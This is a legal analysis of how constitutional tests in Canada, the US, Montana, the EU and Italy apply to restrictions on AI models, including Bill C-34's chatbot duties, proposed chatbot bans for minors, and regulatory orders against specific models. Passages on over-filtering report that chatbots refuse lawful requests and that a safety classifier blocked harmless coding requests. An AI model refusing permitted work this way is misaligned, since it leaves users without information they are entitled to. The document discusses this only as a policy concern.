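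Canada has its own example of a politician misusing licensing power. Frank Roncarelli, a Montreal restaurant owner, posted bail for hundreds of fellow Jehovah's Witnesses arrested for distributing religious literature. In 1946 Quebec's premier, Maurice Duplessis, had the province's liquor commission cancel Roncarelli's licence and bar him from ever getting another. The statute appeared to give the commission unlimited discretion, but in *Roncarelli v Duplessis* (1959) the Supreme Court held that no public official has such discretion and ordered Duplessis to pay damages. The restaurant had closed long before the ruling.

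An AI licensing statute could reduce this danger by allowing refusal only for listed capabilities and forbidding the agency to consider a model's political answers or its developer's public statements. If a minister demanded friendlier answers about the government as a condition of approval, the purpose would be to control content. The government would have almost no chance of justifying that demand, but a developer waiting to launch might still quietly agree to it.

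The statute should therefore require officials to record every condition they request, including informal ones, and to publish how long each developer waited and why the agency refused any model. Little Sisters needed years of litigation to prove that customs officers treated it differently from other bookshops. Published records could let a developer, a user or a journalist notice similar unequal treatment much sooner.

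## Bill C-34 and proposals to keep minors off chatbots

Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026, would regulate how companies run chatbots built on AI models. Unlike a licensing law, it would not determine whether Canadians can get the models themselves. The bill would not bar anyone from using chatbots, but some Canadian politicians want to bar everyone under 16. The duties in the bill have a good chance of passing the Oakes test. A complete ban for under-16s would probably fail, mainly because those duties are a less restrictive way to protect children.

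### What the bill requires of chatbots

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would impose duties on online companies and create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada to enforce them. According to *Canada’s Bill C-34* (2026), a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, a chatbot service is an AI system that the public in Canada can reach through a website or app, and that gives human-like answers its developer has not fully scripted. It must also be able to simulate "a sustained human-like relationship", such as friendship or therapy.

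That condition depends on what a system can do, so it can cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, since a general-purpose chatbot can play a friend or therapist if a user asks. Someone who runs an open-weight model offline at home falls outside the definition. The duties would apply only to services that cabinet designates or whose user numbers pass a threshold in the regulations.

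Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), another law firm's summary, sets out the duties. Operators must take "adequate" measures to reduce the risk that a chatbot gives users harmful content. The bill lists seven categories, including incitement to violence, terrorist material, content that foments hatred and content that induces a child to self-harm. Operators must also reduce the risk of harmful chatbot behaviour, such as posing as a human or a doctor, encouraging suicide, or using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may cut the user off from other people.

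If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, Bill C-34 requires the chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Operators must also publish a safety plan that discloses any criteria they have for reporting dangerous users to the police, though the bill does not require them to have such criteria.

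The Commission could investigate a company, hold hearings and order it to change its safeguards. It could also impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of the company's global revenue, whichever is greater. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion, while a start-up with $2 million in revenue could in theory owe $10 million, five times its revenue. A company that disobeyed an order could be prosecuted and fined up to $20 million or 5 percent of its global revenue. A company could avoid liability by proving due diligence, as McNaughton, Kalinoski and colleagues note in *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*.

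By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and planned to take up amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so Marc Miller, the minister responsible, can largely decide which amendments succeed. The bill must then pass the House and the Senate. Even if it passes, its exact requirements won't be known until the regulations appear. In his testimony to the committee, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill defers, leaving 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission.

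### Age limits inside and outside the bill

The bill would set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The minimum would apply to services that cabinet names in a regulation, and the Commission could exempt a service that gives children adequate safeguards.

The bill sets no such age for chatbots. The Government of Canada's web page *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says protections for younger users of regulated services "can include minimum age restrictions for accounts", but it gives an age only for social media. If cabinet later tried to keep minors off chatbots by regulation, a challenger could argue that a power to require child-friendly design does not include a power to exclude children.

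Calls to keep minors off chatbots came before the bill. The Centre for Free Expression's blog post *Would Banning Children from Social Media and AI Be Constitutional?* (7 May 2026) reports that Manitoba premier Wab Kinew and the federal Liberal Party wanted to keep young people off "all AI chatbots and other potentially harmful forms of AI interaction". The Liberals had held their convention in April. Party resolutions do not bind the government, and the bill it introduced in June left chatbots open to minors.

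### The government's Charter Statement

The Minister of Justice must publish a Charter Statement for every government bill, explaining which rights the bill may affect and what might justify limiting them. The minister tabled the statement for this bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), on 19 October, more than four months after the bill was introduced.

Ten days earlier, in *The Missing Charter Statement* (2026), Geist had criticised the delay. The law sets no deadline, but the minister had already published Charter statements for later bills and could reuse much of the analysis of Bill C-63, a similar bill that died in January 2025. Geist speculated that the government was finding the social media ban hard to defend. The delay left MPs only two days to read the statement before the bill was up for second reading in the House.

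The Canadian Press' *Social media ban for under-16s consistent with Charter, government says* (2026) reports that the government accepts the age limit "has the potential to engage freedom of expression" because it would affect what users can post and read. To justify the limit, the government cites existing age limits for voting and driving, and evidence that social media exposes young people to grooming, bullying and compulsive use. It also says that young people could still browse without an account, and that the Commission could exempt services with adequate safeguards.

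The comparison with driving is weak because driving rarely expresses anything. Voting is a closer comparison, and in *Fitzgerald v Alberta* (2004), Alberta's Court of Appeal upheld a voting age of 18 as a justified limit on a Charter right. But a 15-year-old who cannot vote can still read and argue about an election, and an age limit on social media or chatbots would restrict those activities.

Geist (2026), in *Making the Case Against Its Own Bill*, argues that the power to exempt services undermines the ban because it is an admission that safeguards can deal with the risks. This is a good argument, although an exemption also makes the limit less severe by giving a service a way out of it. That way out may not be available at first, because the age limit could take effect before the Commission can exempt anyone. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) quotes a Conservative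 MP who said that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating.

Apart from the ban and the age checks, Geist says, most of the statement repeats the one for Bill C-63. Arguments about social media do not fully apply to chatbots, because filtering a post removes something one person wrote to others, while filtering a chatbot changes the output of the operator's own product. This should make the chatbot duties easier to defend, at least until a filter withholds lawful information that a user asked for.

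### What Irwin Toy decided about children

The government's best precedent is *Irwin Toy*, in which the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to children, by three votes to two, as a justified limit on expression. The majority accepted that advertisers can easily manipulate young children, who may not realize that an advertisement is trying to persuade them. The evidence was strongest for children six and under, but the majority let Quebec draw the line at thirteen because the province had a reasonable basis for its choice and nobody could identify the exact age at which the danger ends.

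The toy company proposed milder measures, including the broadcasting industry's own code on children's advertising. The majority refused to make legislatures "choose the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". Justice William McIntyre, in dissent, was not satisfied that the advertisements put children's welfare at risk.

This would help a government defend a restriction on chatbots, but Quebec's law took very little away from children. It limited companies' advertising to children but still let them advertise the same toys to parents. A chatbot ban would stop children from asking chatbots questions on any subject, including history. It would also cover 14- and 15-year-olds, who usually know when someone is trying to sell them something.

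Parliament also had an option much closer to Quebec's law. In *The Wrong Ban*, Geist (2026) describes how the heritage committee in June recommended a ban on targeted advertising to children but not a social media ban. The government declined the advertising ban and proposed a social media ban.

Canadian law also gives children more say as they mature. In *AC v Manitoba* (2009), a 14-year-old girl refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. The Supreme Court upheld a provincial law that let judges order treatment for patients under 16, but it read the law as requiring judges to give a young person's views more weight as her maturity increased. A complete chatbot ban would treat a six-year-old the same as a child a week short of 16.

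### The duty and the ban at the early steps

The Centre for Free Expression's post applies the Oakes test to a ban step by step. It predicts that under-16s would be among the challengers, and argues that a ban would limit section 2(b) because talking to a chatbot is expression. Under-16s could add an equality claim, since section 15 lists age as a ground of discrimination.

The duty to reduce harmful output would probably also limit freedom of expression under section 2(b), because most of the bill's categories depend on what words or pictures mean.

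A ban on everyone under 16 is at least clear, whereas critics call the duty vague, especially the part about hatred. But in *Saskatchewan v Whatcott* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld a provincial ban on hateful publications after reading "hatred" to mean extreme forms of detestation and vilification, the same two nouns that Bill C-34 uses. The Conservatives want the criminal law's stricter standard of "intense and extreme" hatred, MediaPolicy.ca reports, while the government answers that nobody can be jailed under the bill. The word "adequate" gives companies less guidance, so much will depend on what the regulations add.

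According to the post, the government's objective is safe because of *Irwin Toy*, but rational connection is more open to dispute. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge blame social media for harm to teenagers, while Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found effects too small to justify sweeping measures.

That dispute would probably not defeat either measure at such an undemanding step, given the deference courts show on contested evidence. The dispute is also about social media, and studies of scrolling are weak evidence of what happens when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, so a government would need evidence about chatbots in particular. The duty is more closely connected to the aim because it directly targets the dangerous answers.

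### Whether safer chatbots could replace a ban

The post predicts that a ban would be hardest to justify at the minimal impairment step of the Oakes test. If the harm comes from inadequate safeguards, a government can require better ones, along with parental controls, time limits or content warnings. According to the post, a court would probably reject a ban because there is no strong evidence that only a ban would reduce the harm.

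The Supreme Court has sometimes required less proof than that. Quebec, for example, did not have to show that only a total advertising ban would work. A government could also point out that parental controls protect only children whose parents use them, and that a teenager can click past a warning. If the government had evidence that suicidal teenagers regularly got around the safeguards, a court might agree that no milder measure would be enough.

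The ban's breadth is a better reason to expect it to fail the Oakes test, since it would treat a mathematics tutor and an app that plays a jealous girlfriend alike. Bill C-34 would also create less restrictive alternatives by requiring companies to interrupt suicidal conversations and avoid manipulative attachment. A government that then excluded minors would have to explain why those duties had failed. It could do so with two years of evidence, but it could hardly do so before the duties took effect.

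The government also could not reuse its point about browsing without an account. A 15-year-old could still read public posts under the social media limit, but a complete chatbot ban would leave her nothing comparable. Banning only chatbot accounts might even backfire, because a company cannot turn on parental controls if it does not know who the user is.

Witnesses before the heritage committee suggested narrower designs for the social media limit. MediaPolicy.ca reports that Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary would delay the limit until the Commission can review safety plans. Geist would remove the ban, write safety standards into the Act, and restrict younger users' access to a platform only if it fails to meet them. His design would also suit chatbots, since minors would lose access only to the unsafe products.

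Parental consent is another option. France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban for under-15s in August 2026. According to Geist, it did so partly because parents had no say. A Canadian challenger would cite that ruling.

The post's conclusion is therefore persuasive for a complete ban that gives parents no role. It would be much less persuasive for a law that kept children under thirteen off companion chatbots unless a parent agreed. Such a law would protect roughly the same children as Quebec's, from similar manipulation, and would still let them use the mathematics tutor.

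### Vague duties and over-filtering

The main objection to the duty is that companies will do more than it requires. In a report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group, Hannaford (2026) predicts that unclear standards and severe penalties will push companies toward "sanitized models" and drive some out of Canada. The Canadian Constitution Foundation, in *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, Explained*, similarly expects chatbots to avoid unpopular views on subjects such as immigration and gender identity.

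Companies have an incentive to filter too much, because they risk a large penalty if their chatbots produce too much harmful content but usually only annoy a customer if they refuse a lawful question. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that the social media provisions don't require operators to adopt measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users’ expression". Even if the same safeguard covered chatbots, it would only let a company avoid filtering too much, not stop it from doing so. Filters also make mistakes, as Anthropic found when the classifier it built for Fable 5 blocked more harmless coding requests.

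It is harder to judge whether companies would leave. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new federal law, so the threat is credible. But Meta gave up only one kind of content and kept its Canadian users. The first reactions to Bill C-34 were milder. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, quotes Google as "committed to working with the federal government" on safety standards. A small foreign developer would have more reason to leave, although it might have too few Canadian users for the duties to apply.

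To follow the emergency rule, a chatbot must detect a suicidal conversation before it can interrupt it, although Osler notes that the bill does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content. Hannaford believes people will avoid sensitive subjects if they know that software may scan their chats or pass them to the authorities. The software may also mistake a novelist's draft for a confession. A challenger could propose a milder rule that lets the chatbot display a helpline and keep answering. The government would need evidence that interrupting conversations saves more people than it drives away.

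Supporters of the bill reply that voluntary safeguards have not kept up with the harm. The briefing note quotes the advocacy group Children First Canada as saying the bill "shifts the burden to where it belongs", and lists the Canadian Medical Association and UNICEF Canada among those who welcomed it. The note also cites a poll in which 77 percent of respondents supported tough enforcement against social media and AI companies. Public support does not justify limiting a right, though, and a court would give more weight to clinical evidence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of an AI safety group, is more guarded in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), where he calls the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details.

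Hannaford would prefer better enforcement of the Criminal Code and clearer civil liability for harmful design, but neither is a convincing substitute. Criminal law punishes people, and when a chatbot encourages a suicide, there may be no one who intended it. Lawsuits can change how companies behave, but MediaPolicy.ca points out that parents can sue only after their children have been harmed.

The duty would therefore probably pass minimal impairment as written. Users could make a stronger over-filtering argument against particular regulations or orders, once they could show which lawful answers they had lost. Parliament could reduce the risk now by making operators report how often their filters block lawful requests, and by requiring the Commission to consider those figures before it penalises anyone.

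### What age checks cost adults

A company cannot keep out 15-year-olds without checking who is older, so the social media limit would also affect adults. A complete ban on minors using chatbots would extend these checks to all chatbot users. Under the bill, chatbot operators would have to check ages only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that their service gave access to pornography.

Geist described two ways of checking age to the committee. A company can demand identity documents, which hackers may steal, or estimate age from a face scan, which cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. He cited the British regulator's view that people who look younger than a threshold set somewhere above 18 would probably need a further check, so many young adults would have to produce documents anyway. Scans are also less accurate for some racialised groups, and people without the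 right papers could lose access altogether. LeBrun (2026) reports in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* that advocacy groups have warned of "significant harms" to vulnerable communities.

MediaPolicy.ca expects less disruption, because platforms could approve most adults using their search and posting history. That may work for someone with ten years of Facebook posts, but a new chatbot user has no history. A company that guessed ages from conversations would also have to analyse some of the most private things people write.

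Hannaford argues that compulsory age checks are an unreasonable search under section 8 of the Charter. The bill's privacy rules weaken that argument, since companies could use the information only to check age and would then have to destroy it. The bank customers in the convoy case had a stronger claim because their information went to the police. Hannaford answers that nobody will know whether a company deleted the data until there is a breach. Geist adds that the bill does not require the documents and face scans to stay in Canada, or the planned privacy review to happen before the age limit takes effect.

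### The final balancing

According to the Centre for Free Expression's post, a complete chatbot ban would cause considerable harm, and its benefits are contested. Young people would lose a way to learn, make art and take part in politics. Some would also lose a private place to ask about abuse at home or their sexual health, although a chatbot may answer those questions badly.

Australia's social media ban, which took effect in December 2025, gives some idea of the benefits. According to figures Hannaford cites from Australia's online safety regulator, platforms deleted 4.7 million accounts, but the share of under-16s who used social media fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Those percentages include use without an account, so they may understate the ban's effect on accounts. But around seven in ten parents whose children had accounts before the ban said the children still had them.

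The Australian regulator blamed poor implementation and pressed for stronger checks. A Canadian government could likewise promise to enforce a chatbot ban more strictly, but adults would then have to provide more documents and face scans, so the harm would grow along with the benefit. Some determined teenagers would also download an open-weight model and run it without safeguards.

The duty does much less damage, because children and adults keep the chatbot and lose only some of its answers. Its benefits are uncertain too. A judge hearing a challenge in the first month would have little more than both sides' predictions. Two years later, a judge could ask how many suicidal users had reached a counsellor and how many ordinary questions the filters had blocked.

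## Tests used outside Canada: Montana, the US Constitution and the European Union

Most frontier models come from American companies, so the US government can cut off Canadians' access more easily than the Canadian government can. The Oakes test does not bind the US government. When a government restricts a right, courts in the United States and Europe ask some of the questions in the Oakes test, but they often cannot help people who lose access to a model.

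### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has a test written specifically for restrictions on computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applies to government actions that restrict private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes and infringe citizens' rights to property and free expression. These actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so the Act covers both personal graphics cards and frontier models. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

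The word "demonstrably" also appears in section 1 of the Canadian Charter. Under both tests, a challenger must connect the restriction to a right before the government has to justify it. This is easier in Montana because the Act covers property as well as expression, and the Charter does not protect property. In Montana, someone who could no longer run her own servers would not have to prove that running them is a form of expression.

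Montana's Act requires the government to have an interest "of the highest order" in protecting the public. This is stricter than the Canadian requirement of a pressing and substantial objective, which most governments can show. The Act's examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and making the operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure plan for the risks. An earlier draft, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), allowed only interests in public health or safety. Legislators removed those words, so the state may rely on other aims too.

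The Act has no separate step for rational connection, but a measure that did nothing to advance its aim could hardly be necessary. Its version of minimal impairment is stricter than Canada's, which lets governments choose from a range of reasonable options. Under the Act, an interest is compelling only if it "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means", so one workable alternative should defeat a restriction. Montana's judges may soften this rule, as the Supreme Court of Canada softened *Oakes* within months. The Act also omits the final balancing step, so a total ban would survive if it were the only way to achieve a compelling aim, however much it harmed the people who used the technology.

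The Act binds the state of Montana and its counties, cities and agencies, but not private companies or the federal government. It therefore did not protect users in Montana when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, just as the Charter did not protect users in Canada.

Even against the state, the Act is weaker than a constitutional right, because a later legislature can repeal it or write an exception. It does not specify who may sue or what a court may order. It covers restrictions on use by a resource's "owner or invitees", so a chatbot subscriber would have to argue that she is the developer's invitee. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* praises the Act for creating "a clear default of freedom". That fairly describes its effect on state and local rules, which might one day include a chatbot law, but not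 the position of someone facing a federal export control.

Legislators in other states have taken up the idea. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 resembles Montana's Act. New Hampshire legislators proposed a state constitutional amendment, which a later legislature could not repeal by an ordinary vote. Neither approach could bind the federal government.

### Levels of scrutiny under the First Amendment

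Montana's legislators took their wording from strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply under the First Amendment. The amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and has no clause permitting reasonable limits, so judges have had to decide which limits are acceptable. They use different tests for different laws.

A content-based law restricts speech because of its topic or message. It faces strict scrutiny, so the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

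In Canada, the same four steps apply whether or not a law targets the content of expression, and the value of the expression affects how strictly a court applies them. In the United States, the level of scrutiny can decide the case. If Congress banned a model because of what it tells people, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. If the ban was about what the model does, the government would argue for intermediate scrutiny, which does not require it to choose the least restrictive measure.

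### Prior restraint and approval before release

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, a leading ruling on prior restraint, the US Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin issued such an order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the order.

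Courts are more willing to accept licensing if it comes with safeguards. *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires the censor to decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and face prompt court review. Other cases require clear standards for refusing a licence. A Canadian statute with published criteria, a 30-day deadline and the burden of proof on the agency would come close to meeting these requirements. The unpublished American review framework would be harder to defend if a developer proved that it was compulsory.

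*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these rules to approval regulation, under which developers need official permission to train or release a model. Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models and want the restrictions to survive in court. They conclude that classifying AI research as secret would be hard to defend because the government would have to meet Stewart's standard. They think requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend, provided the law included the safeguards from *Freedman*.

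Mark and Scher are less certain which level of scrutiny would apply. A regulator that checks whether a model gives instructions for biological weapons must examine text, and the instructions are probably speech, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win by relying on *Holder v Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in resolving conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to show that the groups were about to attack the United States. A developer could answer that the law in *Holder* concerned help to listed organisations, while most of a model's users are harmless.

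In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the kind of destruction by AI that would meet Stewart's standard. The break-in at Hugging Face ten months later gives the government better evidence of danger, but it still doesn't show irreparable damage to the nation.

A court might rule against the government without considering the First Amendment. Mark and Scher argue that no federal agency has clear authority to license frontier models, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to explicitly authorise rules of great economic or political importance. Legion LegalTech's abandoned suit over the June order relied mainly on a similar argument about statutory authority.

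### Code, weights and answers

American judges first considered whether software is speech in disputes over encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had written one called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers read. A federal trial court held in 1996 that source code is speech. An appeal panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999 but did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that a computer runs. The appeal court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so *Bernstein* is not a binding precedent.

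*Junger v Daley* (2000) concerned Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. A different appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's reasons for regulating it. Mark and Scher report that courts have since upheld several rules aimed at what software does, including restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns.

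Mark and Scher use this distinction to divide a model into three parts. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running it, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. It probably does not protect the weights, because they instruct a machine, as object code does, and nobody discusses them number by number. Although the model itself has no rights, the First Amendment probably protects its answers, either because they are the speech of the person who used the model to produce them or because people have a right to receive them.

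Their conclusion about weights is the least secure. A government that banned a vinyl record would be restricting music, even though nobody reads the grooves, and the same argument can be made for weights. The government could reply that a record contains a performance somebody chose to make, whereas a file of weights contains no particular answer until a user asks for one. Even so, a court that protected a model's answers would find it hard to ignore a ban on the file that produces them.

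### TikTok v Garland

A law aimed at something other than speech can still face First Amendment scrutiny if it disproportionately burdens speakers. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that a law against TikTok was such a law. Congress had made it illegal to distribute, maintain or update the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. More than 170 million Americans used TikTok. The Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and unanimously upheld the law a week later.

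The government said the law was meant to stop China from collecting users' personal data and from secretly manipulating what they watched. The first aim has nothing to do with the content of any video, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny. The second aim might be content-based, but the Court did not decide that question because it found that Congress would have passed the law even if data collection had been its only concern.

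TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways of getting it. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand it. The justices considered this fear reasonable, even if China had never used TikTok in this way, because Chinese law required ByteDance to assist with intelligence work and China had spent years gathering data on Americans. Canadian courts accept a reasoned apprehension of harm on much the same basis.

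The Court was less demanding about alternatives than a Canadian court should be. TikTok proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security agreement, but the justices replied that a content-neutral law does not fail just because a milder one might be adequate. Under the Oakes test, the government would have had to explain why these proposals would not work. It might have succeeded, because American officials had negotiated with ByteDance throughout 2021 and 2022 and found its offer inadequate. But a challenger could now point out that Canada accepted binding undertakings from TikTok in March 2026.

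Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral. He also worried that arguments about levels of scrutiny can obscure the constitutional question they are meant to answer. He was persuaded mainly by the seriousness of the danger and by the government's long search for alternatives, which would also be central to a Canadian court's analysis.

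The TikTok ruling would help the US government defend a restriction on a Chinese company's chatbot if the aim was to protect users' data. It would help much less with a restriction on an American model with dangerous abilities. The Court emphasised foreign control and the scale of TikTok's data collection, and said that a law targeting any other speaker would need its own analysis. The Court also deferred to a statute that the House of Representatives had passed by 352 votes to 65 after years of official investigation, whereas the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 by letter three days after the model's release.

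### Why the First Amendment does not help Canadians in Canada

A Canadian in Toronto generally cannot use these First Amendment arguments. *Agency for International Development v Alliance for Open Society* (2020) concerned American funding for the fight against HIV and AIDS abroad. Congress required most groups that took the money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that this condition violated American groups' freedom of speech, but in 2020 it held that their foreign affiliates had no such right. The *TikTok* ruling quotes the principle that "foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights" and applies it to anything ByteDance expressed outside the United States. The same rule generally applies to individual foreigners abroad.

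The Canadians who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 therefore had no claim under either constitution, and could benefit only if someone else sued. Anthropic could have argued that the order restricted its speech, and a successful challenge might have restored the service for everyone. American users can also claim a right to receive speech from abroad. In *Lamont v Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. That precedent would help Americans who wanted to use a Canadian model, but not Canadians in the reverse situation.

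### Article 52(1) of the EU Charter

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a general limits clause much closer to Canada's. Under Article 52(1), a limit on a right must be "provided for by law" and respect the right's "essence". It must also be necessary and proportionate, and genuinely serve a recognised public interest or protect others' rights. Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers".

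Most of these requirements have a counterpart in the Oakes test, but the rule about essence does not. Under that rule, a measure that destroys the core of a right is unlawful regardless of its benefits. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A ban on one chatbot would probably leave the essence of free expression intact, because people could still read and write elsewhere. A ban on all private use of language models would be harder to defend.

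The EU Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the order would have to satisfy Article 52(1) of the Charter. If one country restricted a model purely for its own national security, the Charter might not apply, and users would then have to rely on that country's constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights.

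### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy has restricted two chatbots under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a ChatGPT data breach, the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) gives the legal basis as Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban data processing.

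OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante had not explicitly ordered a block, but a chatbot can hardly serve its account holders without processing their data.

In April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes. The Garante's press notice *ChatGPT* set a deadline of 30 April. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of the month. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy more visible and to let EU citizens refuse the use of their personal data for training.

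A challenger could have argued that the Garante should have left the service running and demanded these changes first. The Garante could have answered that OpenAI made the changes only under pressure. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) takes a similar view, and notes that OpenAI also introduced age verification within weeks of the ban.

No court settled that argument. OpenAI did sue the Garante, but over the regulator's €15 million fine of November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's trial court, annulled the fine because the wrong regulator had imposed it. The judge held that the Italian proceedings should have moved to Ireland once Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024. OpenAI had also complained about the size of the fine and the proportionality of a publicity campaign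 that the Garante had ordered, but the judge did not need to decide either point.

The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the company how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that registered users could still log in through the website. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, again under Article 58(2)(f).

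The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several violations. DeepSeek published its privacy policy only in English, stored users' data in China without the required safeguards, had no representative in the EU and did not properly answer the regulator's questions. The order took effect as soon as the company received it, and disobeying it is a crime. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as continuing in March 2026.

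If a user in Italy challenged the order under Article 52(1), the Garante would have a clear legal basis and a strong objective, since the EU Charter protects personal data as a right in itself. But the order does not discuss users' freedom to receive information, and it imposes a "definitive" limit before the investigation is complete. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 York Region ruling, a Canadian official who overlooked freedom of expression entirely would have difficulty defending the decision.

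The Garante's best answer would be that users lost less than it seems. The order covers only the service that DeepSeek's own companies run, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so someone in Milan could still run one on her own computer or use one hosted by another company.

Another Italian regulator used a milder measure for a different problem. Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026) reports that the competition authority, which also protects consumers, closed a case against DeepSeek in April 2026 after the company agreed to inform users better about the risk of false answers. That agreement is weak evidence against the ban, because a warning can make users more careful but does not protect data stored in China.

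### What another country would need

British courts use a four-step test that Lord Reed set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), where he credited Chief Justice Dickson's analysis in *Oakes*. The case concerned a government order that had shut an Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the UK Supreme Court quashed the order, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling out one Iranian bank when others posed the same risk. Reed disagreed with the majority on that point. A court could similarly ask whether a government had justified an order against one AI developer when its competitors sell similar models.

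Courts could review AI restrictions in this way only if the restrictions limited a right. Freedom of expression is the most likely candidate, but judges would have to accept that it covers a chatbot's answers, even though no person wrote them. A legislature could remove that doubt by protecting people's use of software to find information and write. Adding a property right, as Montana did, would also protect people who own the hardware.

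The right must also bind the government that imposes the restriction. In a federation, a state law like Montana's cannot control national security officials, so the right would have to be in the national constitution. Even then, it would not protect people who rely on imported models if a foreign government ordered the restriction.

Someone must be able to sue and have a reason to. The Garante addressed its order to two companies in China, which had little interest in defending Italian readers' freedom of expression. A developer that needs officials' goodwill may also choose not to sue. Users should therefore be able to challenge a restriction even when the government directs it at the developer, and so should advocacy groups, which sued over Canada's emergency measures.

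Finally, the court must be able to see the evidence. In the TikTok case, the US government filed classified material that the company's lawyers could not read. The justices decided the case without it, which Justice Gorsuch welcomed. In *Bank Mellat*, the British judges held a closed hearing to consider a secret judgment and found nothing in it that affected their reasoning.

An order against a frontier model may be harder to judge on public evidence. If the evidence of danger is secret, the court would need security-cleared lawyers as well as independent experts to test the model. Otherwise, the judge would have only the government's answer on whether a better filter would have been enough.
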